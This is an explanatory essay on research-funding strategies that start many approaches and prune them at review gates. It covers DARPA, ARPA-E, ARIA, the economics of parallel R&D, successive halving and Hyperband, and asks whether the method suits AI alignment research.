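# Funding many research approaches and cutting as evidence arrives: DARPA, ARIA, focused research organizations and AI alignment

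## What fund-many-then-prune means and who practises it

Under fund-many-then-prune, a funder starts many small projects on one problem, reviews them at set dates, stops most of them and puts the remaining money into the few that look best. Its best-known practitioner is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. The US Department of Energy and the British government have since set up similar agencies. The method suits a funder who knows what result it wants but not how to get it. Funders of AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, are in roughly that position.

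### An imaginary program

Suppose an energy agency wants a battery that stores electricity for the grid at under $100 per kilowatt-hour. That target comes from a 2010 storage program at the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), the Department of Energy's version of DARPA. ARPA-E funded only teams that could project that cost, according to *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018), a paper on how DARPA and its imitators work. The rest of this example is invented.

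The agency hires a program manager to design a program, pick the teams and decide on cuts, and gives her $30 million. She publishes a call for proposals and chooses ten. Each becomes a seed project, a small, short first award meant to show whether an idea deserves more money. Here each award is $500,000 for nine months. The funded teams, called performers, are university labs, start-ups and one division of a chemicals firm.

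An approach is one distinct way of attacking a problem, and several projects can share one. Three of the ten teams work on flow batteries, which store their charge in tanks of liquid. Two work on cells that draw oxygen from the air, and the other five each try something that nobody else in the program is trying. The manager is therefore backing seven approaches. If she stops one flow-battery team, two others will still be pursuing that approach, but stopping the only team working on molten metal would end that approach in her program.

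Before any work starts, she sets a go/no-go milestone, a result that a project must reach to continue. Here it is a small test cell that keeps 90 per cent of its capacity after 200 charges. After nine months she holds the first gate, a planned review at which she can stop, change, continue or expand each project. Six teams miss the milestone. Four reach it, but she has money for only three, so she compares them and drops the one whose materials cost most. This last step is a down-select, a cut in the number of competing teams. A team can be dropped at this step even if it did everything it promised.

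The three remaining teams get $3 million each and eighteen months to build a unit the size of a wardrobe. One team finds that its membrane clogs, so the manager moves money from its cost study into chemistry and gives it three more months. Funders call this active project management, which means changing budgets, tasks and deadlines, or ending projects, after the award. At the second and last gate, all three units go on the same test bench, and one team wins $16 million to scale up to a full installation on a working grid.

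The seed projects have cost $5 million, the middle stage $9 million and the scale-up $16 million. The winner has received $19.5 million in all. If the manager had split her budget evenly at the start, as in Azoulay and colleagues' example of an ARPA-E program, each team would have received $3 million.

The agency wants a battery that lasts twenty years, but after nine months the manager has only the 200 charges to judge by. They are an early signal, meaning evidence available at a gate before anyone knows whether the approach finally works. The signal's predictive validity is how well it forecasts final success. Suppose one of the air-breathing cells failed because of a leaky seal, and with six more months to fix the leak, the design would have beaten all the others. Then the manager has made a wrong cut, which means she stopped an approach that would have succeeded. She will probably never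 find out, because nobody goes on to build the battery. If she instead keeps an approach that doesn't work, she will know within a couple of years.

The vocabulary of gates comes from product development. Robert Cooper recounts in *The Stage-Gate Model* that he coined the term "stage-gate", first in print in 1988, for a process that divides a product's path from idea to launch into stages. Before each stage, senior managers decide whether to continue the project, kill it, put it on hold or send it back. Cooper told the consultancy Five is, in *Stage-Gate* (2013), that he developed the process by watching project teams at firms such as DuPont take ambitious products to market successfully.

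### Peer review, and funding people

Much public research funding works differently. A researcher writes a proposal, a panel of experts scores it, and the agency funds the highest-scoring proposals until the budget runs out. Program managers at the US National Science Foundation generally inherit existing programs, have to use such panels, and choose mainly by the panels' rankings, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2021 briefing for Congress, *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*. After the award, the researcher runs the work and the funder seldom intervenes. Some grants come up for renewal, which gives the funder a chance to stop, but by then the original award has been spent.

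So the funder makes nearly all its judgements when it knows least. Azoulay and colleagues also argue, drawing on a large literature on peer review, that reviewers tend to mark down novel ideas. Averaging the scores makes this worse, because it favours proposals that nobody much objects to.

A funder can also treat reviewers' scores as advice, as ARPA-E's program managers do when they choose projects. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney used the agency's internal records to count the funded projects that would have been rejected under a ranking by average score. These made up more than half of the 22 awards in one program and about half of all projects the agency funded from 2009 to 2015. The portfolios also contain more projects on which reviewers disagreed, and the paper treats disagreement as a measure of technical uncertainty.

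Ending weak projects early limits what the agency loses on uncertain or controversial picks. Azoulay and colleagues suspect that freedom in choosing projects and close management afterwards are worth more together than apart, so an agency that copied only one might do worse than it hoped. They say nobody has yet explored this interaction. Two of them sat on the National Academies committee that assessed ARPA-E, which means they know the agency well but also that they are not complete outsiders.

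By contrast, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity that pays for biomedical research, funds "people, not projects". It picks scientists and lets them choose, and change, what they work on. In 2011, Pierre Azoulay and two other economists compared HHMI's scientists with similarly qualified scientists whose National Institutes of Health grants had aims set in advance, and found that the HHMI group published more high-impact papers.

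If freedom helps good scientists to explore, a manager with milestones should get in their way. Azoulay and colleagues answer that in an ARPA-style agency the program manager does the exploring, by taking risks, tolerating failures and changing direction, while the performers give up some of their freedom. That seems right as far as it goes, but it makes the agency only as good as its managers, as they concede. The HHMI comparison also settles little about battery research, because it counted papers in the life sciences and an energy agency wants devices that work. It does suggest that control does some harm, which the gains from pruning would have to outweigh.

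Azoulay and colleagues sort funders by who comes up with the idea and who controls the work afterwards:

| | Researcher controls the work | Funder controls the work |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher proposes the idea | HHMI, some programs of the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation | Venture capital |
| Funder sets the mission | Gates Foundation, Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | DARPA, ARPA-E |

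Fund-many-then-prune belongs in the right-hand column, because a funder who gives up control after the award cannot prune.

### The funders

The US Department of Defense created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in February 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and added "Defense" to the name in 1972. DARPA runs no laboratories. About 100 program managers, most of whom stay for three to five years, spend its budget on contracts with companies, universities and other laboratories. They can end a project that falls behind milestones set in advance if their superiors agree. According to DARPA's *Our Mission*, the agency has $4.322 billion for the 2026 fiscal year and funds "seedlings", small efforts to move a concept from "disbelief" to "mere doubt".

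Congress authorized ARPA-E in 2007 to do the same thing for energy. It first funded the agency in fiscal 2009, with $15 million in regular funds and $400 million from that year's economic stimulus (Congressional Research Service, 2015). ARPA-E programs always have a narrow scope and a limited life, usually about three years, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). Since 2019 the agency has also run SCALEUP, which gives larger awards to earlier winners whose basic concept has already worked. A National Academies committee wants Congress to triple SCALEUP's funding from roughly $40 million a year to $120 million, as Lowry (2026) reports in *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*. The administration, however, has requested about $200 million for the whole agency for 2027, down from $350 million in 2026, according to the Department of Energy's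 *Advanced Research Projects Agency* budget document.

The British government announced the formal establishment of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) on 26 January 2023 (*Research agency supporting high risk, high reward research formally established*, 2023) and backed it with £800 million (*UK creates ‘high-risk, high reward’ research funding agency*, Physics World, 2023). ARIA received at least £1 billion more in the June 2025 Spending Review. Science Business describes it as one of several national agencies that follow DARPA at least in part. ARIA calls its program managers Programme Directors and its performers Creators. It also awards "opportunity seeds" of £10,000 to £500,000, and tells applicants that it expects many of these projects to show that the idea wasn't feasible.

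A focused research organization (FRO) is a single non-profit team that works like a start-up and has funding for a fixed term. It builds one public good, such as a dataset, a scientific instrument or a piece of software, that is too big a job for a university lab and too unprofitable for a company. Convergent Research, an American non-profit founded in 2021, has launched several. No teams compete within an FRO's budget, so there are none to cut, but a backer can still release the money in stages and stop if the work goes badly.

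### Alignment research as a candidate

Developers do not write the behaviour of a modern AI system line by line. They train it on large amounts of data, and what comes out may differ from what they wanted in ways they fail to notice. Alignment researchers try to close that gap, and they disagree about how to do it. Their main approaches include these:

- Interpretability: researchers study the computations inside a trained model to work out how it reaches its outputs.
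- Training methods: developers change what a model learns from, for instance by having people compare its answers and training it towards the ones they prefer.
- Oversight by AI assistants: people use AI systems to help them check work that is too long or too difficult for them to judge unaided.
- Formal verification: researchers try to prove mathematically that a system, or a smaller program that vets its actions, stays within a written specification.
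- Theory: mathematicians and philosophers try to say exactly what it means for an artificial agent to have a goal, or to accept correction.

These approaches rest on different assumptions. Formal verification helps only if someone can write down what "safe" means in the case at hand, while interpretability depends on people being able to make sense of what they find inside the model. Funders have no settled way of ranking such approaches beforehand, and a panel of experts would mostly reproduce the disagreement. Funding all of them at full scale would cost too much, so starting many cheaply and using the results to decide which to continue looks like the sensible course.

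This kind of contest may not suit alignment research. The battery teams were rivals and the agency needed only one winner, but alignment approaches often depend on each other. A funder might want interpretability to check whether a training method has worked, and would then regret having cut it for losing a contest with that method.

The larger doubt is what evidence the manager would have to judge at the gate. Azoulay and colleagues think the ARPA model fits only missions with quantifiable goals and milestones that a manager can track. Their example of a poor fit is the BRAIN Initiative, the American effort to transform the understanding of the human brain, because nobody can practically measure how far scientists understand it. Interpretability researchers have a similar ambition for artificial networks. Theory fits even less well. It resembles the work of a scientist who complained to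 Cooper, "Your process is killing my project!" because he had to present a business case at the gate before he knew what his substance was for.

Formal verification and training methods do better here, since a proof either checks or fails and a trained model can be tested. But a funder wants to know how an approach will work on AI systems more capable than any it can test at the gate. Judging at nine months whether the battery cell would last twenty years posed the same problem, but engineers have run many batteries to failure and know how early fade relates to late failure. Pruning alignment research sensibly depends on whether its early signals predict later results nearly as well.

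## Why backing many approaches and cutting later can beat choosing at the start

How predictive an early signal needs to be depends on what it costs to get and how much money is still unspent when it arrives. Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, began working this out in the late 1950s, after noticing how seldom new weapons turned out as planned. Klein (1962) reported in *The Decision Making Problem in Development* that only three of 24 weapon systems ended up with the engine their planners had first chosen. Of six fighter planes that RAND studied closely, five needed extensive airframe changes and three ended up in a different role from the one the Air Force had planned.

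Anyone who picks a single design at the start relies on forecasts of that quality. Klein argued that a buyer can reduce the uncertainty. Engineers learn as they build and test, so the buyer can pay for some of that learning before committing the rest of the money.

### Nelson's fighter planes

Richard Nelson, another RAND economist, asked how many competing designs the Air Force should start. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he argued that running parallel projects in the early, cheaper stages may be the most efficient way to do research and development. He thought this worked best when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which design was best, and a prototype cost little compared with the whole system.

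He illustrated this in a 1961 paper with a hypothetical fighter plane. Scherer retells the example in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011). Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Test flights then show whether the design is good or poor. Each design has a 40 per cent chance of being good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months. A poor design also works in the end, but needs another $100 million and 50 months. If several designs turn out good, the Air Force picks one at random to finish.

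With one prototype, the expected total cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million. A second prototype adds $10 million but raises the chance of at least one good design from 40 to 64 per cent. A good design saves $50 million later, so the expected saving is 0.24 × 50 = $12 million, and the expected total cost falls by $2 million. The plane also arrives seven months sooner.

A third prototype raises the chance of a good design by only 14 percentage points, which saves $7 million, less than the prototype costs. But it also saves another four months. Nelson assumed that each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, which makes a third prototype just worth building but not a fourth.

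| Plan | Expected cost ($m) | Expected months | Cost including delay ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

The last row reflects Scherer's objection that Nelson compared only plans in which all the prototypes start together. The Air Force could also build one, finish it if it is good, and start a second only if the first is poor. This would be cheaper than any of the parallel plans but much slower. On these figures, it is the better plan only if a month of delay costs less than about half a million dollars, so the case for parallel approaches depends heavily on how much the funder loses by waiting.

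Scherer also calculated the results of combining simultaneous and successive trials. In one example, each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1 per cent chance of success, and a success earns $25,000 a year. If all the trials must run in the first year, the most profitable plan is to run 108, which gives a 66 per cent chance of success. With two yearly rounds, the most profitable plan allows for up to 174 trials and has an 83 per cent chance of success. It can allow for more trials because the second round is unnecessary if the first succeeds. Adding a second round raises profit substantially, but a third and fourth add little.

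The Manhattan Project is a famous real example. In 1942 the American authorities were backing five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb. They expected each to cost about $100 million, and they carried four into production. The ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the gas centrifuge was among the two or so best prospects, and somebody choosing a single method then might well have chosen it. The centrifuge proved intractable, and the authorities cancelled its plant in November 1942. Whether that was a mistake depends on the deadline, because the centrifuge could not have helped in 1945 but decades later became the preferred method of poorer countries that wanted enriched uranium.

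### Which approach to try first

A funder who can afford to try approaches only one at a time has to choose their order. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solves this problem, and the solution seems odd at first.

A firm has two candidate technologies, alpha and omega, for making a product more cheaply, and it will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and will save either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20 per cent chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. Interest is 10 per cent a period. Alpha is cheaper to develop, quicker and less risky, and its average saving is higher. Developed alone, alpha has an expected value of 55.5 after interest and development costs, and omega 19.7.

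Although alpha had looked far better on every count, the firm should develop omega first. If omega succeeds, the firm stops and spends nothing on alpha, and if it fails, the firm can still develop alpha. Starting with omega is worth 56.3, slightly more than the 55.9 from starting with alpha.

Weitzman's general version has a searcher called Pandora facing closed boxes. Each has its own opening cost and its own range of possible rewards. She opens them one at a time and keeps the best reward she finds. He gives each box a reservation price, which is the sure reward that would leave her indifferent between taking it and paying to open the box first. Leaving interest aside, the reservation price z of a box with cost c and uncertain reward x solves

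c = E[max(x − z, 0)].

Ignoring interest, a box's reservation price z is the value at which the cost of opening the box equals the average amount by which its contents exceed z, counting zero when they fall short. Pandora should open the box with the highest reservation price next, and stop once she holds a reward higher than the reservation price of every box still closed. With interest included, the reservation price is about 58.0 for omega and about 55.8 for alpha.

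A box's reservation price depends only on the upper end of its range of prizes, because the reason to open a box now is the hope of ending the search. If a box costs c to open and holds a prize R with probability p and nothing otherwise, its reservation price is R − c/p. When every box offers the same prize, Pandora should start with the one that has the highest chance of success per dollar. When the prizes differ, it can be better to open a risky box with a large prize before a safer one with the same expected gain. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, explains a similar example by noting that a searcher who opened the safer box first would open the other one next whatever she found.

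Weitzman acknowledged that in his model Pandora can't open two boxes at once, give up on a box halfway as a funder can at a gate, or learn about one box from another. In *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, Doval (2017) found that the best order and the stopping rule can both change if the searcher may take a box without looking inside, much as a funder might scale up an approach without a seed project. Weitzman's rule can therefore help a funder decide which long shots to examine early, but not how many to fund or when to cut them.

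### The right to stop

A financial option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later at a price fixed now. Options on volatile shares cost more than options on steady ones, because the holder gains if the price rises and can decline to buy if it falls. Economists call a similar right over a project a real option. A funder who has paid for a seed project can later choose whether to pay for the scale-up.

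*Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, by Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, uses a two-stage project to show how the option to stop partway changes a funding decision. Suppose the first stage costs 5, the second costs 100, and the finished project is worth 95 on average. A funder who must commit to both stages at the start should refuse, since 95 is less than 105. But suppose the first stage will show whether the true value is nearer 135 or 55, with equal chances. The funder can then stop if it is nearer 55. Half the time she gains 35 from the second stage, half the time nothing, and she always pays 5, so the project is worth 12.5 to her on average. It is worth starting only because she can stop after the first stage, even though the 5 may look wasted when she does.

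Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, applied the idea to a 1980 question: whether the US government should subsidize liquid fuel made from coal. They assumed that $10 billion of subsidies would resolve uncertainty about cost with a standard deviation of $10 a barrel. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the program unless experts expected coal fuel to be cheaper than imported oil. If the government could stop along the way, it should start even if experts expected coal fuel to cost up to $11 a barrel more than imported oil. That cutoff rises with the amount of uncertainty a program can resolve. Their formula assumes that the government reviews the program continuously, but they suspected that three or four stopping points would do about as well. That fits Scherer's finding that a second round brings most of the gain.

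A manager can benefit from the option to correct a project as well as the option to stop it. *Project Management Under Risk* (Huchzermeier and Loch, 2001) added this option of corrective action, in which the manager spends money midway to put the project back on course. The battery manager who moved money from a cost study into chemistry was using it.

More uncertainty does not always make flexibility, the ability to change course, more valuable, though people often sum up this literature that way. *On the Value of Flexibility in R&D Projects* starts from Huchzermeier and Loch's model and reaches different results. More uncertainty about how much the market will pay raises either the value of the project or the value of flexibility. More uncertainty about how development will go or what the market will require can raise or lower the value of flexibility, with no general rule.

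The value of a gate also depends on how early and cheaply the developers can resolve the uncertainty. Klein imagined a $100 million project in which the developers learn nothing until they have spent all of it. However uncertain such a project is, the funder may as well act as if the first estimate were right, because no new evidence arrives until the money is gone.

### A budget of 110

In an invented example, a funder has 110 units of money. A seed project costs 2 and a scale-up 20, so funding one approach through both stages costs 22. Each approach has a 10 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, and only one needs to work to solve the problem.

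If the funder chooses at the start, she can fund five approaches to completion. All five fail with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so she has a 41 per cent chance of success.

If she cuts later, she can seed fifteen approaches for 30 and have 80 left, enough to scale up four. The eleven she drops cost 22, the same as funding one approach in full. Compared with choosing at the start, she fully funds one fewer approach but tries ten more.

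What she gains depends on the test at the gate. Suppose it passes 80 per cent of the approaches that would work and 30 per cent of those that would fail. Out of 1,000 seeds, 100 would work and 80 of them pass. The other 900 would fail, and 270 of them pass as well. So 350 pass, of which 80 work, and a project that passes has a 23 per cent chance of working. In general, if p is the chance that an approach works, s the share of working approaches that the test passes, and t the share of failing ones it rejects, then

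chance that a passer works = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)(1 − t)).

If all four places go to approaches that passed, the chance that all four fail is 0.771⁴ = 0.35, so at least one succeeds 65 per cent of the time. About one time in six, however, fewer than four of the fifteen pass, and the funder has to fill the remaining places with rejects, each of which has only a 3 per cent chance of success. Allowing for that, pruning succeeds about 62 per cent of the time.

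| Plan (each costs 110) | Test at the gate | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| Five approaches to the end | none | 41% |
| Seed 15, scale 4 | coin flip | 34% |
| Seed 15, scale 4 | passes 80% of working, 30% of failing | 62% |
| Seed 15, scale 4 | perfect | 79% |
| Seed 25, scale 3 | passes 80% of working, 30% of failing | 54% |

If the test is no better than a coin flip, she scales four approaches at random, and the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34 per cent. She has then spent 22 units on information that doesn't help her choose. Even with the real test, she misses every approach that would have worked, when there is at least one among the fifteen, in 17 cases out of 100. Seeding more approaches doesn't always help, because with 25, more pass the test than she can afford to scale.

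Pruning breaks even when the four scaled approaches have the same chance of at least one success as the original five. If x is the average chance of each of the four, then (1 − x)⁴ = 0.9⁵, which gives x = 12.3 per cent. The test only has to raise the average from 10 to 12.3 per cent. Even a weak test can do that, because working approaches need to pass only about 1.27 times as often as failing ones, for example 80 per cent of the time against 63 per cent.

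Even if a funder thinks there is only a one in four chance that the test is as good as the one in the table, and that it is otherwise a coin flip, pruning does very slightly better than choosing at the start. A misleading test is much worse than a useless one. If it passes 30 per cent of working approaches and 80 per cent of failing ones, pruning succeeds only 15 per cent of the time. A test can mislead like this if the best approaches mature slowly and look weak when tested.

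The result also depends on cheap seeds. If the seed costs 5 and the scale-up 17, an approach still costs 22 in full, but the funder can seed only eight and scale four. With the 80/30 test she then succeeds about 50 per cent of the time. That still beats 41 per cent, but the gain has fallen from 21 points to 9. Nelson's condition was that prototypes cost little compared with the whole system, and Klein's study of radar programs suggests that they often do. In ten of the dozen programs he examined, the developers spent several times as much after the first full-scale test as before it.

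The example assumes that a second working approach adds no value, which fits a contest for one battery better than it fits alignment research. Pruning still does better if every success counts. Funding five approaches to the end yields 0.5 working approaches on average, while pruning with the 80/30 test yields about 0.86.

### Ranking instead of pass or fail

The evidence at a gate is often a score, and the funder wants the best approach she can find. Suppose the approaches' early scores and final values both follow bell curves, with a correlation of ρ between them. If ρ is 1, the score predicts the final value perfectly, and if ρ is 0, it carries no information.

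The funder picks the highest of n scores. On average the highest of n draws from a bell curve lies m_n standard deviations above the mean, where m_5 is about 1.16, m_10 about 1.54 and m_20 about 1.87. Only the fraction ρ of a high score carries over to the final value, since the rest is luck that doesn't repeat. So the approach she picks beats the average by

ρ · m_n standard deviations.

With ten approaches and a correlation of 0.5, the chosen approach is on average 0.77 standard deviations better than one chosen at random, which puts it ahead of about 78 in 100 approaches.

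Going from ten seed projects to twenty raises the gain by about a fifth, and so does improving the correlation between early test results and eventual value from 0.5 to 0.6. Once a funder has a dozen or so seeds, improving the test may well be cheaper than adding more seeds.

Real research payoffs are more lopsided than a bell curve. Scherer cites studies in which the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48 and 93 per cent of profits. To see how this affects the number of approaches worth backing, he simulated someone throwing darts at a board of 100 prizes, most small and a few enormous. At $6,000 a throw, a thrower with perfect aim would take about 22 throws, one for each prize worth more than that. A thrower with no aim did best on average with 50. The results varied so much that the exact number means little, but they suggest that a funder who can't tell the big prizes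 from the small ones should back more approaches if each one is cheap enough.

### When approaches fail together

We have assumed so far that each approach succeeds or fails independently of the others. Scherer warns that this does not hold when one organization launches several projects but favours certain broad technical approaches. For example, three flow-battery teams could all fail because of one property of the liquid they all use.

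Suppose all the approaches in the 110-unit example depend on one assumption that has an even chance of being true. If it is true, each approach works with probability 20 per cent, and if it is false none does, so each still has a 10 per cent chance overall. Funding five to the end then succeeds 34 per cent of the time and pruning with the 80/30 test 43 per cent, which reduces the gain from pruning from 21 percentage points to 9. Even a perfect test raises the success rate to only 48 per cent, because half the time the assumption is false and no approach works. If the approaches either all work or all fail, funding five, fifteen or a hundred of them gives the same 10 per cent chance of success.

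The gain from ranking similarly shrinks to ρ · m_n · √(1 − r) if a share r of the variation in final value is common to all the approaches and the score measures only the differences between them. If half the variation is common, the funder loses about 30 per cent of the gain.

A funder can therefore do more by adding an approach that would fail for a different reason than by adding another team to an approach she already has. Teams working on related projects can still learn from each other, which Scherer counts in favour of running them in parallel. But fifteen seed projects that all rest on one untested idea could fail together if that idea is wrong.

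### The Covid-19 vaccines

Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine program of 2020, spread its risk in this way. Its managers chose six candidates that used three different mechanisms, known as platforms, to provoke an immune response, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech used messenger RNA, AstraZeneca and Janssen used a harmless virus as a carrier, and Novavax and Sanofi–GSK used a protein from the coronavirus. If one platform had failed outright, four candidates would have remained.

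By 15 October 2020, the program had announced more than $10 billion for the six, according to GAO. A vaccine typically takes ten years or more to develop. The companies saved time by combining or overlapping trial phases and by starting large-scale manufacturing before they had the results, which risked making doses nobody could use. GAO reported that, at the end of January 2021, five of the six were in phase 3, the large final trials, and two of those, Moderna's and Pfizer–BioNTech's, already had emergency authorization. Janssen's received it in February.

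Britain's Vaccine Taskforce, which the government set up in spring 2020, built a similar portfolio. By the end of that year it had agreements, some of them provisional, for seven vaccine candidates on four platforms. The British regulator authorized the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020.

The vaccines are good evidence for Nelson's argument about delay. Each month without a vaccine cost far more than a redundant factory, so it made sense to pay for several candidates to the end. They are weaker evidence for cutting later, because both governments cut few candidates between the initial selection and the final trials. No one knows how a government that backed only one candidate would have fared, either. It would have had a vaccine in December 2020 if it had chosen Moderna, but would have waited much longer if it had chosen Sanofi and GSK.

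The governments also had a final test that they trusted. In Phase 3 trials, researchers gave tens of thousands of volunteers either the vaccine or a comparison injection and counted who fell ill. Regulators who had judged vaccines for decades then reviewed the results. This took months, whereas most other funders wait years for final results, and alignment researchers have no equivalent trial.

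## How fast to cut when some approaches show results late

The funder in the 110-unit example cut only once, after every seed project had received the same amount. She could instead cut in several steps, spending very little before the first gate and more before each later one. Computer scientists have worked out much of the mathematics for this because they face a similar problem. Before engineers train a machine-learning model, they must choose settings called hyperparameters, such as how strongly the model adjusts after each mistake. They can list hundreds of combinations, but fully training a model with each one would take too much computation.

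### Successive halving

One answer is successive halving, which *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) took from earlier statistical work and applied to hyperparameters. A funder using it for research would split her budget equally over a fixed number of rounds. In each round she would divide the money equally among the remaining approaches, compare their results and drop the worse half, until one approach was left.

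With 16 approaches and 64 units of money, there are four rounds of 16 units:

| Round | Approaches running | New units for each | Total each has had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 15 |

The winner ends up with 15 units, compared with 4 if the funder had split the money evenly. When Jamieson and Talwalkar tried the method on real models, it typically matched the accuracy of standard methods in about a tenth of the time.

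Now suppose that one of the 16 approaches is the best but shows nothing until it has received 5 units, while the other 15 show partial results from the first unit. The late approach comes last at the first gate, and the funder cuts it. The same thing would happen every time she ran the program. To give all 16 approaches 5 units before the first gate, she would need a budget of 320, five times what she has.

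She could instead pick four approaches at random and run two rounds of 32 units, so each approach gets 8 units before she cuts anything. She has a one-in-four chance of picking the late approach, and if she does, she will see it work. However, if the best approach is a quick one, she also has only a one-in-four chance of picking it, while starting with all 16 would find it for certain. Between these two plans, she should start with 16 unless she thinks it more than 75 per cent likely that the best approach is a late one.

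Jamieson and Talwalkar assume that each approach's score eventually settles at a final value. A funder can safely rank two approaches once each score is closer to its final value than half the gap between the two final values. Successive halving is sure to find the best approach if the budget is large enough, but the budget it needs depends on how slowly the slowest score settles, which nobody knows in advance. As they point out, a score could take arbitrarily long to settle, so disappointing results can never rule out that an approach is the best.

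### Hyperband and the choice of speed

A funder with a fixed budget can test many approaches briefly or a few for longer. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) introduces a method of the same name that does both by running successive halving several times. Each run cuts at a different speed and uses a fresh random sample of settings and a roughly similar budget.

In the main example, the engineer keeps the best third of the settings at each cut and never spends more than 81 units on one setting. The fastest run starts with 81 settings at 1 unit each, then trains the best 27 to 3 units, the best 9 to 9 units, the best 3 to 27 units and the best one to 81 units. Slower runs start with 27 settings at 3 units each, 9 settings at 9 units, or 6 settings at 27 units. The slowest run trains 5 settings to the full 81 units and cuts none early.

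Li and colleagues prove that Hyperband needs a budget larger than successive halving would need if the engineer already knew the best number of settings to start with, but only by logarithmic factors, which grow slowly as the budget grows. In the 81-unit illustration there are five speeds, so trying them all takes about five times the budget of running the right one alone. The proof requires that scores eventually settle and that the engineer draws the settings at random from the same pool. It doesn't guarantee that Hyperband will find a particular approach that shows results late, because that approach survives only if it lands in one of the slow runs.

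The 64-unit funder can hedge in the same way. She could spend 32 units on eight approaches, halving their number repeatedly once each has had one unit, and the other 32 on four approaches that get 8 units each with no early cut. The table compares her plans, assuming that quick approaches rank correctly from the first unit and that the late one beats them all once it has had 5 units.

| Plan for 64 units | Finds the best approach if it is quick | Finds it if it shows nothing before 5 units |
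|---|---|---|
| Start 16, halve each round | 100% | 0% |
| Start 4 with 8 units each | 25% | 25% |
| Halve 8, give 4 others 8 units each | 75% | 25% |
| Start 10 with 5 units each, give the best the remaining 14 | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The hedge is never worse than starting with four. The last plan does far better on late approaches, but only a funder who knows that the delay is 5 units would choose it. Asking researchers in each field how long such work usually takes to show results may therefore help more than refining the schedule of cuts.

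In Li and colleagues' experiments, cutting quickly usually worked well. On a small image-recognition network, the run that cut second fastest did best, and Hyperband nearly matched it. In most of the other tests, the run that cut fastest beat Hyperband, and they write that in hindsight they should have used only that run. They also describe a kind of problem that suits their method badly. Some models sort data with branching trees of questions, and the right depth for the trees rises with the amount of data. An engineer who compares depths on a small sample will therefore tend to choose trees too shallow for the full data. A funder who compares approaches at a small scale will likewise tend to undervalue one that works only at a large scale.

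### Where research differs

An engineer tuning a model scores every setting the same way, usually by the model's error on data held back from training, but a funder may have to compare one team's proof with another team's prototype. DARPA avoided this problem in its speech programs by testing every team on the same task, but many fields have no such task.

An engineer can also save a half-trained model and resume training later at little cost, but a research team that loses its funding breaks up. Its members take other jobs, its equipment goes elsewhere and students choose other subjects. If the funder changes her mind five years later, she may have to pay for much of the early work again.

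Jamieson and Talwalkar's analysis also assumes that an approach's results don't depend on the funder's choices. Researchers who know a gate is coming will work towards it, perhaps by switching to an easier version of the problem that produces results in time. This may save a slow approach from an early cut, but it makes the results at the gate a poorer guide to what the approach can eventually achieve.

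Reviews also cost money. Successive halving with 16 approaches needs 30 assessments, which a computer can make in minutes, but a funder may need a site visit for each. All this suggests that a research funder should hold fewer reviews than an engineer would, and hold the first one later.

### The case of neural networks

Neural networks are the best-known example of an approach that looked like a failure at an early gate. A neural network is a set of simple connected units. Engineers train it on examples, adjusting the strength of the connections when the output is wrong. The main rival to neural networks in the 1960s was symbolic AI, in which programmers write facts and logical rules for a computer to apply.

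In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a network with a single layer of adjustable connections. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that such networks can't learn some simple tasks. One is to turn on a light only when exactly one of two switches is on. If the four possible settings of the switches are drawn as the corners of a square, the two that should turn on the light are diagonally opposite. A single-layer network can only divide the square with one straight line, and no straight line separates those two corners from the other two. A network with a second layer can do the task, but researchers then had no widely accepted way to train one.

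After this, DARPA largely abandoned neural networks for symbolic AI, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989). The study reports on a review that DARPA commissioned when interest revived. The review ran from October 1987 to February 1988, and its panels heard some 250 presentations. One speaker, the physicist Richard Feynman, asked what good neural networks were, how anyone knew, and how well other techniques did the same job. The panels had only modest answers. They looked at 77 applications and found four in use, including a program that judged loan applicants and a device that steadied the signal on long-distance telephone lines. The panels still concluded that the field had not deserved its bad reputation.

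The study recommended spending $400 million over eight years, according to Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*. DARPA instead announced $33 million over 17 months, after which it would review the results and decide whether to spend more, as Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* called the plan a "seed grant" program. This was a sensible way to limit the risk, but neural networks did not win general acceptance until about 2012, and no review after 17 months could have shown how well they would eventually work.

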